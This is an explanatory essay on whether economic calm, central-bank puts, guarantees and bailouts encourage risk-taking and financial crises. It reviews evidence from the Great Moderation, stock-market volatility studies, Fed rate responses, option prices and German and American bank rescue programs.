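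People who want central banks to act in a crisis disagree about what the banks should do beforehand. Some want a central bank to "lean" against a boom by raising interest rates more than inflation requires. Others want it to wait and cut rates after the crash. In a speech on 19 December 2002, Alan Greenspan argued that a central bank can't reliably identify a bubble and shouldn't use interest rates to fight one. The Cato Institute's *Subprime Monetary Policy* objects that a Federal Reserve that ignores rising asset prices but responds to falling ones creates moral hazard.

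The losses in 2007–08 fell on heavily indebted banks, and cleaning up proved much harder than after the 1987 crash, when the losses fell mostly on shareholders. In a 2005 review of Greenspan's record, Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis had defended waiting until after a crash to act, noting that the collapse of technology shares after 2000 had led to only a small recession and no large bank failures. Equitable Growth's *Alan Greenspan Misjudged the Risks in the Mid-2000s* explains that Greenspan trusted the Fed to keep financial trouble away from jobs and output, as it had after 1987.

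That failure doesn't mean higher rates would have worked. Blinder (2010) discussed a study of the American and British housing bubbles that leaned towards raising rates early, though it estimated that higher rates would have made the bubbles only modestly smaller. A central bank trying to stop a housing boom this way might have to raise rates so far that it causes the recession it wants to avoid. It may also lack a clear signal, since *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reports that countries don't typically grow unusually fast before a crisis. Cerra and Saxena would rely first on financial regulation, and have central banks consider financial risks if regulation isn't enough.

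Jeanne and Korinek (2013), in *Macroprudential Regulation Versus Mopping Up After the Crash*, also looked beyond interest rates to macroprudential regulation, which means rules that limit risk across the whole financial system, such as limits on borrowing. In their model of fire sales, a government should generally both restrain borrowing in advance and help after a crash. Good regulation also reduces the pressure on the central bank to give excessive help later, which makes its promises easier to keep. If borrowers can evade the rules, the government should rely on help afterwards but commit to giving less of it.

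In the 2020 version of their paper, Jeanne and Korinek describe two cases in which regulation would be unnecessary. In the first, help costs nothing and goes to everyone, so no bank can get more of it by taking more risk. In the second, a credible promise to lend prevents crises altogether, much as deposit insurance prevents runs in Diamond's example. Outside these cases, cleaning up after a crisis reduces the need for prevention but does not remove it. In *The Crisis* (2010), Greenspan still doubted that regulators could forecast trouble, but he accepted that banks had held too little capital and cash to stop it from spreading.

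### A break-even calculation

The disagreement between critics and defenders can be put as a sum. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose small crises come every 10 years and cost 3% of a year's output, while large ones come every 50 years and cost 20%. The average yearly cost is

3%/10 + 20%/50 = 0.3% + 0.4% = 0.7%

Suppose a policy removes all the small crises but makes large ones more frequent. If large ones come every *T* years, the yearly cost is 20%/*T*. This is lower than the 0.7% yearly cost without the policy as long as large crises come less often than about every 29 years. If they still came every 50 years but grew worse, the policy would lower the yearly cost as long as each one cost less than 35%.

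The case for stopping crises early depends on the costs. *The Costs of Crises Revisited*, from the Mercatus Center, estimates the cost of the American panic of 1893 at 21%, close to the 20% used here for a large crisis. It puts the Great Depression at about 41%.

| Small crisis, every 10 years | Large crisis, every 50 years | Average yearly cost | Policy pays if large crises are at least this far apart |
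|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 0.70% | 29 years |
| 1% | 20% | 0.50% | 40 years |
| 3% | 41% | 1.12% | 37 years |

A critic has to show that stabilization makes large crises about 75% more frequent in the first row, but only 25% more frequent in the second. The calculation also assumes that one crisis costing 20% is as bad as 20 crises costing 1% each. Romer and Romer found little evidence that the harm grows out of proportion to the financial distress, but their data cover rich countries from 1967 to 2012, so they include nothing like the Depression.

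Crises do more damage if they lower output permanently, as Cerra and Saxena describe, but outcomes with and without early intervention can still be compared. Suppose each small crisis permanently lowers output by 1% and each large one by 10%. If, without intervention, small crises come every 10 years and large ones every 50, they reduce output by an average of about 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3% a year. A policy that stops all the small crises lowers this average loss if large crises are more than about 33 years apart.

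The method fails if the large crisis ends output permanently, because an average yearly cost assumes that later years will come. The comparison then depends on the number of years before the disaster. With small crises, the economy can expect 50 years at 99.7% of full output, equivalent to 49.85 years at full output. Without them, it produces at full output until the disaster. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the disaster forward by no more than 0.15 years on average, or about eight weeks. In the original calculation, it could bring the large crisis forward by 21 years and still break even.

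## The Great Moderation and the long record of calm before crises

Economists can't tell from theory how much worse or more frequent large crises become when policy stops the small ones, so they have looked for evidence in the quiet decades before 2008 and in records of stock markets and bank failures that go back to 1800.

### How calm was the Great Moderation?

The standard deviation of yearly growth in American output fell from 2.7 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 1.6 in 1984–2001, according to James Stock and Mark Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), the paper that gave the Great Moderation its name. Between 1983 and late 2007 the United States had only two recessions, in 1990–91 and 2001, and each lasted eight months. In a speech in February 2004, Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that since the mid-1980s the variability of quarterly output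 growth had halved and the variability of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds.

Petrella, Jensen and colleagues (2017) found in *Leverage and Deepening Business Cycle Skewness* that the standard deviation of yearly growth fell from 3.07 points before 1984 to 1.75 afterwards, even with the severe recession of 2007–09 included.

Share prices did not become steadier when output did. Jordà and colleagues measured how far each strayed from its trend in 17 advanced economies. Between 1948–71 and 1972–2013, the standard deviation fell from about 3% to 2% for output but rose from about 20% to 25% for share prices.

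### Structure, policy or luck

In his speech, Bernanke compared three explanations for the Great Moderation. The economy may have changed so that shocks do less damage, policymakers may have become better at offsetting them, or the shocks may have been smaller.

Computers helped companies keep smaller stocks of unsold goods, so they no longer had to halt production for months to clear a backlog. Services, which fluctuate less than manufacturing, became a larger part of the economy, and households could borrow more easily to get through a bad year. But most of these changes were gradual, whereas American volatility dropped fairly suddenly around 1984. Stock and Watson also found that the shift to services explained little of the drop. Other economists pointed to weaker unions. Jordà and colleagues think this plausible for the United States and Britain, but volatility fell in nearly every advanced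 economy.

The case for better policy rests partly on timing. Under Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, and afterwards it reacted to rising inflation more firmly than it had in the 1970s. Stock and Watson estimated that better policy accounted for 20 to 30% of the moderation, and smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices for another 20 to 30%. They could describe the remaining 40 to 60% only as unknown forms of good luck, because economic forecast errors had shrunk for reasons they could not identify.

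Bernanke thought that some of what looked like luck was the result of policy. If people trust the central bank to keep inflation low, they don't demand higher wages when oil becomes more expensive, so the same rise in the oil price does less harm and a statistician would record a smaller shock. The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much of the unexplained share it accounts for.

Critics of stabilization object only to the part of the calm that policy produced. If Stock and Watson's estimate is right, policy accounts for 0.2 to 0.3 points of the 1.1-point fall in volatility. Even that part could have come from ordinary control of inflation rather than from rescuing banks or investors.

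### The warnings of 2003 and 2005

Some economists suspected a hidden danger while the calm lasted. In August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, presented *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They argued that success against inflation had removed a check on lending booms. A boom used to push up consumer prices, which led the central bank to raise interest rates and end the boom. Once people trusted inflation to stay low, a boom could run for years before prices rose, and until then the central bank had no ordinary reason to act. Borio and White wanted supervisors to watch debt across the whole financial system, and central banks to be willing to raise rates against a dangerous boom even when inflation was low.

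Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the same conference in 2005. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, focused on how investment managers were paid. Suppose a fund collects 1 a year for insuring buildings against an earthquake and has to pay 30 if one happens. If the chance of an earthquake is 4% a year, the fund loses 0.2 a year on average. But about two in three such funds would get through ten years without a loss, and their managers would earn bonuses for what looked like skill. Rajan thought that managers had reason to take hidden risks of this kind, and to take the same ones as their rivals so that they would not look worse. He warned that banks might stop lending to one another if large losses came and nobody knew which banks had them.

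The conference was a tribute to Alan Greenspan's years at the Federal Reserve, and Rajan got a cool reception. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied that new financial instruments had spread risk more widely and made the system more resilient. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, considered the premise misguided and slightly Luddite. He compared modern finance to air travel, which has spectacular accidents but is still a great improvement on earlier forms of travel. The break-even calculation uses the same reasoning, which is sound as long as the accidents stay rare enough.

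In August 2007 banks stopped lending freely to one another, which supported Rajan's argument, though he had not given a date or singled out mortgages. He had blamed pay and competition, and said low interest rates added to the temptation to take risks, so the crisis could prove him right without proving that calm was the cause. Borio and White came closer to blaming calm, because they argued that low and stable inflation lets a boom last longer.

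### Debt before 2008 and the other suspects

In the last years of the Great Moderation, bank lending to households and companies in the countries that Jordà and colleagues studied rose from a little under 80% of yearly output in 1995 to more than 110% in 2007. Mortgages accounted for 72% of the rise in this ratio between 1960 and 2012. The danger was hard to see in some of the usual measures. At the peak of the boom, American households' debt was falling relative to the value of their homes, even as it soared relative to their incomes. Major banks' capital also looked sound in 2006–07 because boom prices had raised the value of their assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that, by one measure, leverage at the five big Wall Street investment banks had reached as high as 40 to 1.

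Calm is only one possible reason for this borrowing. Bernanke argued in 2005 that countries such as China and the oil exporters were saving far more than they invested at home. They put much of the difference into American bonds, which held down long-term interest rates and made mortgages cheaper. Lending practices also changed. Subprime loans, made to people with poor credit records, grew from under a tenth of new American mortgages in 2003 to about a fifth in 2006. Many lenders sold these loans at once, so they had little reason to care whether the borrower could pay.

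The Commission's majority stressed weak supervision and concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. Three of the dissenting members pointed out that housing booms and bank failures had also occurred in European countries with different rules, which suggests that weak American supervision was at most part of the explanation.

The Great Moderation reached nearly all the rich countries but the banking crisis did not, so calm and growing debt were not enough to produce one. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) lists 15 countries that had banking crises in 2007–09. Spain is on the list and Australia isn't, although bank lending had grown since 1960 by 111% of output in Spain and 112% in Australia. Lending had grown less than half as much in Germany, which is also on the list, partly because German banks had bought American mortgage bonds. Australia did have the advantage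 of strong Chinese demand for its minerals, and its government guaranteed bank deposits in October 2008.

### How easier borrowing can smooth booms and deepen busts

Easier borrowing can also produce calm and fragility together. Suppose a company owns land worth 100, pledged as collateral, and never needs more than 92 of debt. If banks lend up to 60% of the land's value, the company always borrows as much as it can. If they lend up to 90%, it borrows 90 when the land is worth 100. When the land's value rises to 110, it borrows only 2 more, because it needs no more than 92. When the value falls to 90, the bank's limit falls to 81 and the company has to repay 9. The table gives the change in its borrowing, assuming that land values of 90, 100 and 110 are equally likely.

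| Lending limit | Land rises 10% | No change | Land falls 10% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of value | +6 | 0 | −6 | 4.9 |
| 90% of value | +2 | 0 | −9 | 4.8 |

With the looser limit, volatility is slightly lower, but the worst outcome is half as large again and the results are negatively skewed.

*Leverage and Deepening Business-Cycle Skewness* (Jensen, Petrella and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the same team's study, builds a model of a whole economy around this mechanism. The team had noticed that American growth became lopsided as it became calmer. Before 1984, swings above and below the average were about equal in size. Afterwards, the downward swings were about 35% larger. The change did not come only from the 2008 crisis, since the skewness of yearly growth had already moved from −0.09 before 1984 to −0.70 between 1984 and mid-2007. The later period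 contains few recessions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but growth became more negatively skewed in all seven large economies the team examined.

To see how much of this lopsidedness could be explained by borrowing, Petrella and colleagues fitted the model to American data from before 1984 and then loosened its lending limits in line with what happened later. The looser limits accounted for up to half of it. Swings became steadily smaller in good times and larger in bad times. Total volatility rose at first and began to fall only once households could borrow about 80% of the value of their collateral. Petrella and colleagues therefore say that higher leverage cannot explain the Great Moderation by itself.

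In this account, deregulation lets people borrow more, and the borrowing makes booms calmer and busts deeper, which reverses Minsky's order of cause and effect. A calm period followed by a crash would fit either account. Evidence from American states fits the emphasis on debt. The ten states with the most household debt relative to income grew about as fast as the ten with the least before and after the 2007–09 recession, but their output fell much further during it.

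### Two centuries of stock market calm

The broadest direct test of the slogan is a study by Danielsson and colleagues, who collected monthly share prices for 60 countries. The British and American records begin in 1800, and most of the others begin after the First World War. The inflation-adjusted prices give about 3,700 annual observations of volatility, each for one country. The crisis dates come from a database by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which lists 259 banking crises for these countries. Many of those crises seem to have happened before the country had usable share prices. When Danielsson and colleagues group the crises into episodes, they list only about 110, which is consistent with the average risk they report of about 3% a year.

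Volatility that is low for Turkey would be high for Switzerland, so Danielsson and colleagues compared each country with its own past. They estimated a slow-moving trend in each country's volatility, using only data available at the time, and recorded how far volatility was above or below it. They then tested whether the average deviation over the previous five years helped to predict the start of a banking crisis. They controlled for income, inflation, public debt, the quality of political institutions, and differences between regions and decades.

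The level of volatility did not predict crises once they made these allowances, but volatility below its trend did. They report that a 1% fall in volatility leads to a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis. Their table of results shows that the 1.01% must be in percentage points. The estimated coefficient is −0.31, so each point by which volatility falls short of its trend multiplies the odds of a crisis by e^0.31, or 1.36. Volatility one point below trend for five years therefore goes with a crisis risk of about 4% a year instead of 3%. An increase of 1.01% of the existing risk would raise it only to 3.03%.

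| Years over which volatility is averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of a crisis per year, in percentage points | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The effect is largest at five years and no longer statistically significant at eleven. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few quiet years to become bold, and that after a decade they are used to the quiet and it no longer encourages them. That is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect peaks at exactly five years.

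Unusually high volatility may be just as dangerous as low volatility. Its estimated effect, 0.66 points, was too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the effect of low volatility. Countries that had suffered a crisis in the previous five years were less likely to start another. This might reflect caution, although some may still have been in the earlier crisis and so could hardly have started a new one.

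Low volatility is a useful but noisy warning signal. Given one country-year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, the signal ranks the crisis year as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A signal of about that quality might catch 70% of crises but also go off in 30% of other years. In 1,000 country-years with 30 crises, it would correctly warn of 21 and raise 291 false alarms. Some of the accuracy may also come from hindsight, because the model adjusts for region and decade, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which decades will have many crises. When Danielsson and colleagues removed those adjustments in one check, low volatility still mattered, but a standard measure of the whole model's fit fell from 0.106 to 0.029. In a stricter test, they predicted each year from 1981 to 2010 using only earlier data, and low volatility still had some predictive value.

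### Where the volatility evidence is thinner

Although the study covers 211 years, about three-quarters of the 2,134 country-years in its main regression come from after 1945. Between 1800 and 1913 there was no significant link between calm and later crises, and the estimate had the opposite sign. Danielsson and colleagues explain that few people owned shares then, and most banks were partnerships whose owners risked their own fortunes. This makes sense, but it means the pattern is specific to modern finance and is not a general law.

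The link also disappeared with Romer and Romer's crisis dates, which cover 24 rich countries from 1967. It was also absent with the original dates for the same countries and years, so the shorter sample is probably the reason. Over the whole period, the effect in developed countries was larger than average, at 1.4 percentage points.

Crises tend to come in waves, which can make one event look like many. As a check, Danielsson and colleagues grouped them into 48 episodes and found that volatility in the previous five years had averaged 0.53 points below trend. But volatility was below trend before only 27 of the episodes and above it before 21, including Japan's crisis of 1992 and the Scandinavian ones a few years earlier. Without three crises in Argentina and one in Peru, all between 1989 and 2001, the average deviation from trend is −0.01 points. Both countries went through hyperinflation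 around 1990, which probably raised the trend so much that the years afterwards looked calm in comparison, though few people would call them stable.

Danielsson and colleagues then tested the two steps in between. In credit data from 37 countries since the 1960s, they found that lending rose above its trend after quiet periods. In the results table, each point of low volatility goes with about 2.6 points of extra credit relative to output, although the text gives 0.73% without explaining the conversion. The leverage of financial firms moved in the same direction in data from 31 countries since the 1980s, but that test has only 118 observations, fewer than four per country.

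These results fit the claim that calm leads to borrowing, but they give less support to the claim that calm causes crises through borrowing. If low volatility caused crises mainly by encouraging credit, its effect should shrink once the researchers account for credit. In the regression that includes credit, the coefficient is −0.51, larger in magnitude than the original −0.31, though the sample is half the size, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The measure of credit may be too crude, since it covers the amount of bank lending but not its quality, or calm may work through something else.

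The calm measured in the study differs from the calm Bernanke described, since average stock market volatility across the countries studied was higher from 1985 to 2006 than in any of the earlier periods. Volatility could still be low by a country's own recent standards, and it was below trend before 2007. But the data don't record why a market was calm, so the study cannot show that policies that steadied output or rescued banks made crises more likely.

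### Credit and the worst years

Jordà and colleagues studied debt rather than calm. They split each country's years since 1950 into those when bank lending was high relative to output, by that country's own standards, and those when it was low, and compared growth in output per person. The last two columns of the table adjust for lasting differences between countries and for growth in the world economy.

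| | High credit | Low credit | High credit, adjusted | Low credit, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Skewness | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Growth in the worst tenth of years is below | −1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

High-credit years had lower volatility and clearly more negative skewness, as the example of the company with land would suggest. The last row shows that, without the adjustment, the worst tenth of years looks 1.5 points worse when credit is high, but that gap is no bigger than the gap in average growth. Credit was low during the fast growth after the war and high in the slower decades that followed, so growth in bad years was also lower when credit was high. The difference vanishes after the adjustment. Any extra tail risk that comes with high credit must therefore lie in events rarer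 than one year in ten, and rich countries have had few of those since 1950.

The same data contain some support for letting credit grow. Since the Second World War, expansions with fast credit growth lasted about ten years on average, compared with seven for the others, and output grew slightly faster during them. The recessions that followed were a little longer and deeper. Jordà and colleagues put the net gain at nearly 11% of output over the cycle, or almost 1% a year. That overstates the gain, because a ten-year expansion adds more output than a seven-year one even at the same growth rate. Dividing each cycle's total growth by its length gives roughly 2.3% a year with fast credit growth and 2.0% without, a small advantage where critics of credit booms would have expected a loss.

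### The quiet decades after 1945

The 1950s and 1960s are evidence against the claim that calm reliably leads to crises. Stock markets were much less volatile than they had been between the wars, and output strayed about half as far from its trend. Yet Danielsson and colleagues list only one banking crisis between 1948 and 1972, in Uruguay in 1971. Bank lending did rise in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, from an average of 32% of output in 1950 to 59% in 1970. But among rich countries in general, lending was returning to the level that had been normal from about 1900 until it collapsed in the Depression and the war.

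Tight regulation is the most obvious reason. Governments restricted the movement of money across borders and controlled what banks could do. France, for example, directed where savings went. Governments also offered more protection than before 1930, including deposit insurance in the United States and several other countries. According to the moral hazard argument, this protection should have led banks to gamble more. It didn't, most likely because they had few ways to gamble. Minsky wanted roughly this combination of protection and tight regulation.

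Other conditions besides regulation were different, however. Debts were low and people remembered the Depression, as Minsky described, and countries rebuilding from war grew fast enough that most loans were repaid. From the 1970s, governments removed many of the controls and banking crises returned, but by then debt had risen again and growth had slowed. We therefore can't tell from the return of crises how much each change contributed. A defender of Minsky can also say that the calm took 25 years to weaken finance, but that gives up the idea that a long calm is a sign that a crisis is near. The controls also had drawbacks, since some governments used them to steer people's savings into public debt.

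### Evidence since 2020

Newer research has found stronger warning signs than calm. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found that after credit and asset prices had both risen quickly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for low volatility, because they describe extreme booms, whereas one point of low volatility is a modest change. Still, a supervisor who can observe credit and prices has less need to infer danger from quiet markets. *The Impact of Risk Cycles on Business Cycles* (2023), a later paper by Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, found that when people perceive little risk, growth rises at first and later reverses.

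Leverage has recently grown in a calm American market, though outside the banks. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026), the two main forms of borrowing by large hedge funds more than doubled between 2019 and mid-2025, to around $3 trillion each. During 2025, hedge funds' positions in US government bonds and related contracts grew by $1 trillion to an estimated $4.1 trillion, while volatility stayed low. The office, which is part of the Treasury, warns that the bond market could come under stress if funds close these positions quickly.

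Hedge fund leverage is at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for most of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's latest *Financial Stability Report*, from November 2026, for the Chinese news service Yicai. By contrast, household debt, which did much of the damage in 2008, is below its historical median relative to output and still falling. Yields and volatility in the government bond market have risen since the spring. Funds that set their leverage by recent volatility may now have to reduce it, and the largest of these funds hold many of the same bonds.

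## Evidence on central-bank puts, guarantees and bailouts

Studies of interest-rate decisions, option prices and individual banks come closer than country histories to showing whether bankers take risks because they expect a rescue. Country histories can't show this because too many other things differ between countries and decades. Economists have asked whether the authorities step in when prices fall, whether investors pay more for assets because they expect this, and whether banks take more risk as a result. The answers can differ, since investors could pay more in expectation of a rescue that never comes.

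### How the Federal Reserve responds to falling shares

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2021), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that since the mid-1990s, falls in American share prices between Federal Reserve meetings have predicted cuts in short-term interest rates. In the 2020 version of the paper, a 10% fall between two scheduled meetings (there are eight a year) in 1994–2008 predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year. Rises in share prices mostly didn't predict rate changes, so the response was asymmetric, like the payoff of a put option. The pattern is absent from late 1982 to 1993, although people often trace the idea of the Fed put to the Fed's response to the 1987 crash.

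Shares and interest rates might fall together because both respond to bad economic news, so Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen examined the minutes of 184 Federal Reserve policy meetings between 1994 and 2016. The minutes mention the stock market 975 times, about a third as often as they mention employment and unemployment. Rate cuts tended to follow when policymakers talked about falling shares, but talk of rising shares did not predict rate increases. In 38% of the mentions, policymakers treated the market as something that affects the economy, most often because people who have lost wealth spend less. They treated it as a forecast of the economy in only 8%.

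The Fed could still have been reacting too strongly. To check, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen compared the Fed staff's forecasts with those of private forecasters and with what later happened. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, associated with a 10% fall in share prices.

| | Economic growth over four quarters | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff forecasts | −0.96 | +0.47 |
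| Private forecasts | −0.88 | +0.54 |
| What happened | −0.97 | +0.62 |

The Fed's staff gave falls in share prices about as much weight as the later data justified. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also found that when they added the Fed's own forecasts of growth and inflation to an equation for its rate changes, the estimated effect of falling share prices shrank by 69%, and what remained was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

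This is a good answer to the complaint that the Fed looks after shareholders for their own sake, but a weaker answer to the moral hazard argument. A rate cut made to protect jobs also supports share prices, so an investor who expects the cut has the same reason to take risks whatever the Fed's motive.

Policymakers knew about this problem but rarely acted on it. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found only 13 explicit mentions of a Fed put in the transcripts up to 2013, seven of them in 2007, and several participants, including Ben Bernanke, denied that the Fed had such a policy. The minutes contain 70 passages on whether easy policy was encouraging risk-taking or instability, but none attributes the worry to "all" or "most" participants. Members dissented in 97 of the 2,102 votes they cast between 1994 and 2018. In 25 of those dissents, a member who wanted tighter policy cited risk-taking that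 the Fed's own policy might cause. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen conclude that concern about moral hazard is unlikely to have kept the Fed from cutting rates.

### What option prices reveal about expected rescues

An investor who wants protection against a crash in bank shares can buy a put on each bank or one put on an index of the sector. Suppose the sector consists of two banks whose shares are worth 100 each. Each separate put pays if its bank's shares fall below 80, and the index put pays if the two together fall below 160.

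| Share prices after a crash | Separate puts pay | Index put pays |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 and 40 | 80 | 80 |

The separate puts never pay less than the index put, so they should cost at least as much. But if banks mostly crash together, the two kinds of protection pay nearly the same amount and should have similar prices. Kelly and colleagues found that the price gap widened during the crisis of 2007–09, even though bank shares moved together much more closely, which should have narrowed it. The separate puts never cost more than 3.3 cents extra per dollar of protection between 2003 and 2007, but the difference reached 12.4 cents in March 2009.

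The wider gap makes sense if investors expected the government to save the sector but not every bank in it. Suppose they expected it to save one of the two banks, which turns the bottom row of the table into the top one. The index put then loses more of its value than the separate puts, because its payment falls by three-quarters, from 80 to 20, while theirs falls by half, from 80 to 40.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that the expected rescue made protection for the whole sector 73% cheaper on average during the crisis. They put the average subsidy to shareholders at $282 billion, but call their figures approximations because they depend on the model. Two other findings support their explanation. Adjusted for changes in risk, the gap grew by 31% on average in the five days after announcements that made a bailout more likely, and shrank by 38% after announcements that made one less likely.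 No such gap appeared in 2000–02, when technology shares crashed by a similar amount but nobody expected the government to save the sector.

If investors expect a rescue, crash protection may become cheaper even as a crash becomes more likely. Supervisors and others who use market prices to measure risk could then mistake the lower price for lower risk.

Creditors seem to have expected help too. Hett and Schmidt studied how closely a firm's debt followed its share price, which should depend on how risky the firm is if creditors expect to bear losses. They found that this market discipline weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed, particularly for investment banks and large institutions. The government rescued AIG and guaranteed money market funds in the same week that Lehman failed, which may explain why letting Lehman fail did not make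 creditors more careful.

### The promise to buy bonds in March 2020

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. The total value of these bonds rose by between $500 billion and $1 trillion, but the Fed bought less than $15 billion of them. Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025), in *Whatever It Takes?*, attribute the difference to what investors expected the Fed to do if things got worse.

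Haddad and colleagues compared option prices before and after the announcement. Some options pay only if bonds fall a long way and others only if they rise, so their prices show how much support investors expected in each case. The 2023 version of the paper calculates that if bond prices would otherwise have fallen by 30%, investors expected the policy to raise them by 35%, leaving them 5.5% down. If prices would have risen by 10% anyway, investors expected the policy to add only 1%. At least half of the recovery in bond prices came from the support that investors expected in bad conditions.

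If each dollar of purchases always moves prices by the same percentage, investors must have expected the Fed to buy up to $450 billion after a 30% fall in prices, about 30 times what it actually bought. Counting only actual purchases therefore greatly understates the commitment that investors thought the Fed had made. But the promise may also have prevented the panic that would have made large purchases necessary, much as deposit insurance can prevent a run.

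After the program ended, the risk of a crash in corporate bonds followed the risk of a crash in shares much less closely than before, which suggests that investors expected the Fed to return in the next emergency. Haddad and colleagues also found that investors expected more support in bad conditions from other programs, including bond purchases in Europe and the American bank rescue of 2008. They say that such distorted prices could lead companies and investors to take more risk, but they did not test whether this happened.

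Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen looked for an effect of low perceived risk on borrowing. In the years up to and including the 2008 crisis, securities brokers and dealers had higher leverage when option prices implied that the stock market would be calm. Households and the financial sector as a whole did not show this pattern, and it was no longer statistically significant for brokers and dealers once the data included the years after the crisis. Markets can also be calm for reasons unrelated to the Fed, so this is weak evidence that the put itself increased leverage. Better evidence comes from banks that gained or lost a specific protection.

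### German banks that expected a bailout

Governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so comparing rescued banks with others can't show whether the prospect of rescue encourages risk-taking. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) therefore relied on differences in regional politics, which should affect a bank's chance of rescue without directly affecting its risk. They used actual rescues and failures to estimate how likely each German bank was to receive help if it needed it, then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

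The data cover all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8% of them were in distress, meaning they could not have survived without outside capital or a merger. About three-quarters of the distressed banks received capital. Dam and Koetter found that the yearly probability of distress was 6.6% for a bank whose expected chance of rescue was one standard deviation below average and 9.4% for a bank whose chance was one standard deviation above.

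That increase of more than two-fifths is large, but the estimate assumes that regional politics affects a bank's risk only through the chance of rescue. The assumption could fail if politicians also press local banks to make bad loans. *The Political Economy of Decentralization* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2020) gives it some support, finding that distress at German savings banks was not related to the timing of elections, though this doesn't rule out other kinds of political influence.

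In the 2011 version of their paper, Dam and Koetter report that supervisors reduced the extra risk-taking that came from expecting a bailout when they acted directly against a bank's managers, such as by dismissing them. Penalties helped somewhat, and warnings made no difference.

### What happened when Germany withdrew a guarantee

Until 2001, German governments guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks, small lenders owned by local authorities. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. They would not cover debts that the savings banks took on after July 2005. The change is a useful experiment because it came from a dispute over subsidies and not from a financial crisis.

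Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compared 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006 with 877 German banks that the ruling didn't affect. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers, and the other banks showed no such change. The 2012 version used the accounts of almost 88,000 business borrowers to measure the effect. The average borrower's financial health score improved by 7.7%, the average loan shrank by 17.5%, and interest rates rose by 0.88 percentage points even though borrowers were safer. The savings banks that had gained most from the guarantee reduced their risk most.

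Investors also demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds around the time of the announcement, while the interest on other banks' bonds did not change. The experiment therefore supports the claims that investors price a guarantee and that banks respond to it. However, some of the firms that lost credit may have had good projects, in which case the savings banks' shift to safer portfolios hurt the local economy.

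The same ruling had the opposite effect on another group of German banks. The Landesbanken, large regional banks that served the savings banks and also did business abroad, lost their guarantees on the same timetable. Hainz and her coauthors found that these banks began lending to riskier borrowers after the announcement, especially the banks that expected to lose most of their future profits. This fits the theories in which protection makes banks more careful by giving their owners more to lose. The Landesbanken could also go on selling guaranteed bonds until 2005, so they had four years to raise cheap money and find uses for it. Even within one country, the effect of removing a guarantee depended on the bank's business and on how the government removed it.

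### American banks that received capital in 2008–09

The Capital Purchase Program was the largest early part of the American rescue program of 2008. Through it, the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial firms. Banks had to apply, and the authorities turned some of them down. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that were approved with similar banks that weren't.

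In the 2012 version of the paper, Duchin and Sosyura collected records for 521 listed firms, of which 416 applied and 329 won approval. Compared with the rejected banks, the approved ones did not increase their total lending noticeably but moved towards riskier loans. Their acceptance rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points. They also bought more risky securities and fewer safe ones. Their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6%, yet a measure of their risk of default rose by 21.4%. Capital rules did not reflect the change because the banks mostly swapped safer assets for riskier ones within the same regulatory category.

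Fifty-one of the approved firms never took the money, and approved banks that went without it increased their risk by about as much as those that did. This suggests that approval itself mattered, perhaps because managers took it as a sign that the government would protect them again. The Treasury's conditions and the extra cash are therefore less likely to have caused the increase.

The main weakness is that the authorities did not choose banks at random. They tended to reject weak banks, which may then have had to cut risk because they were short of capital. Duchin and Sosyura matched banks on their finances and also used political connections to predict approval, and both methods gave similar results. But they acknowledge that the approved banks might have become even riskier without the aid. Their main sample leaves out 17 of the largest firms, though adding these made little difference.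 Esade's *Risky business* describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, which also found that bailouts encouraged rescued institutions to take risks.

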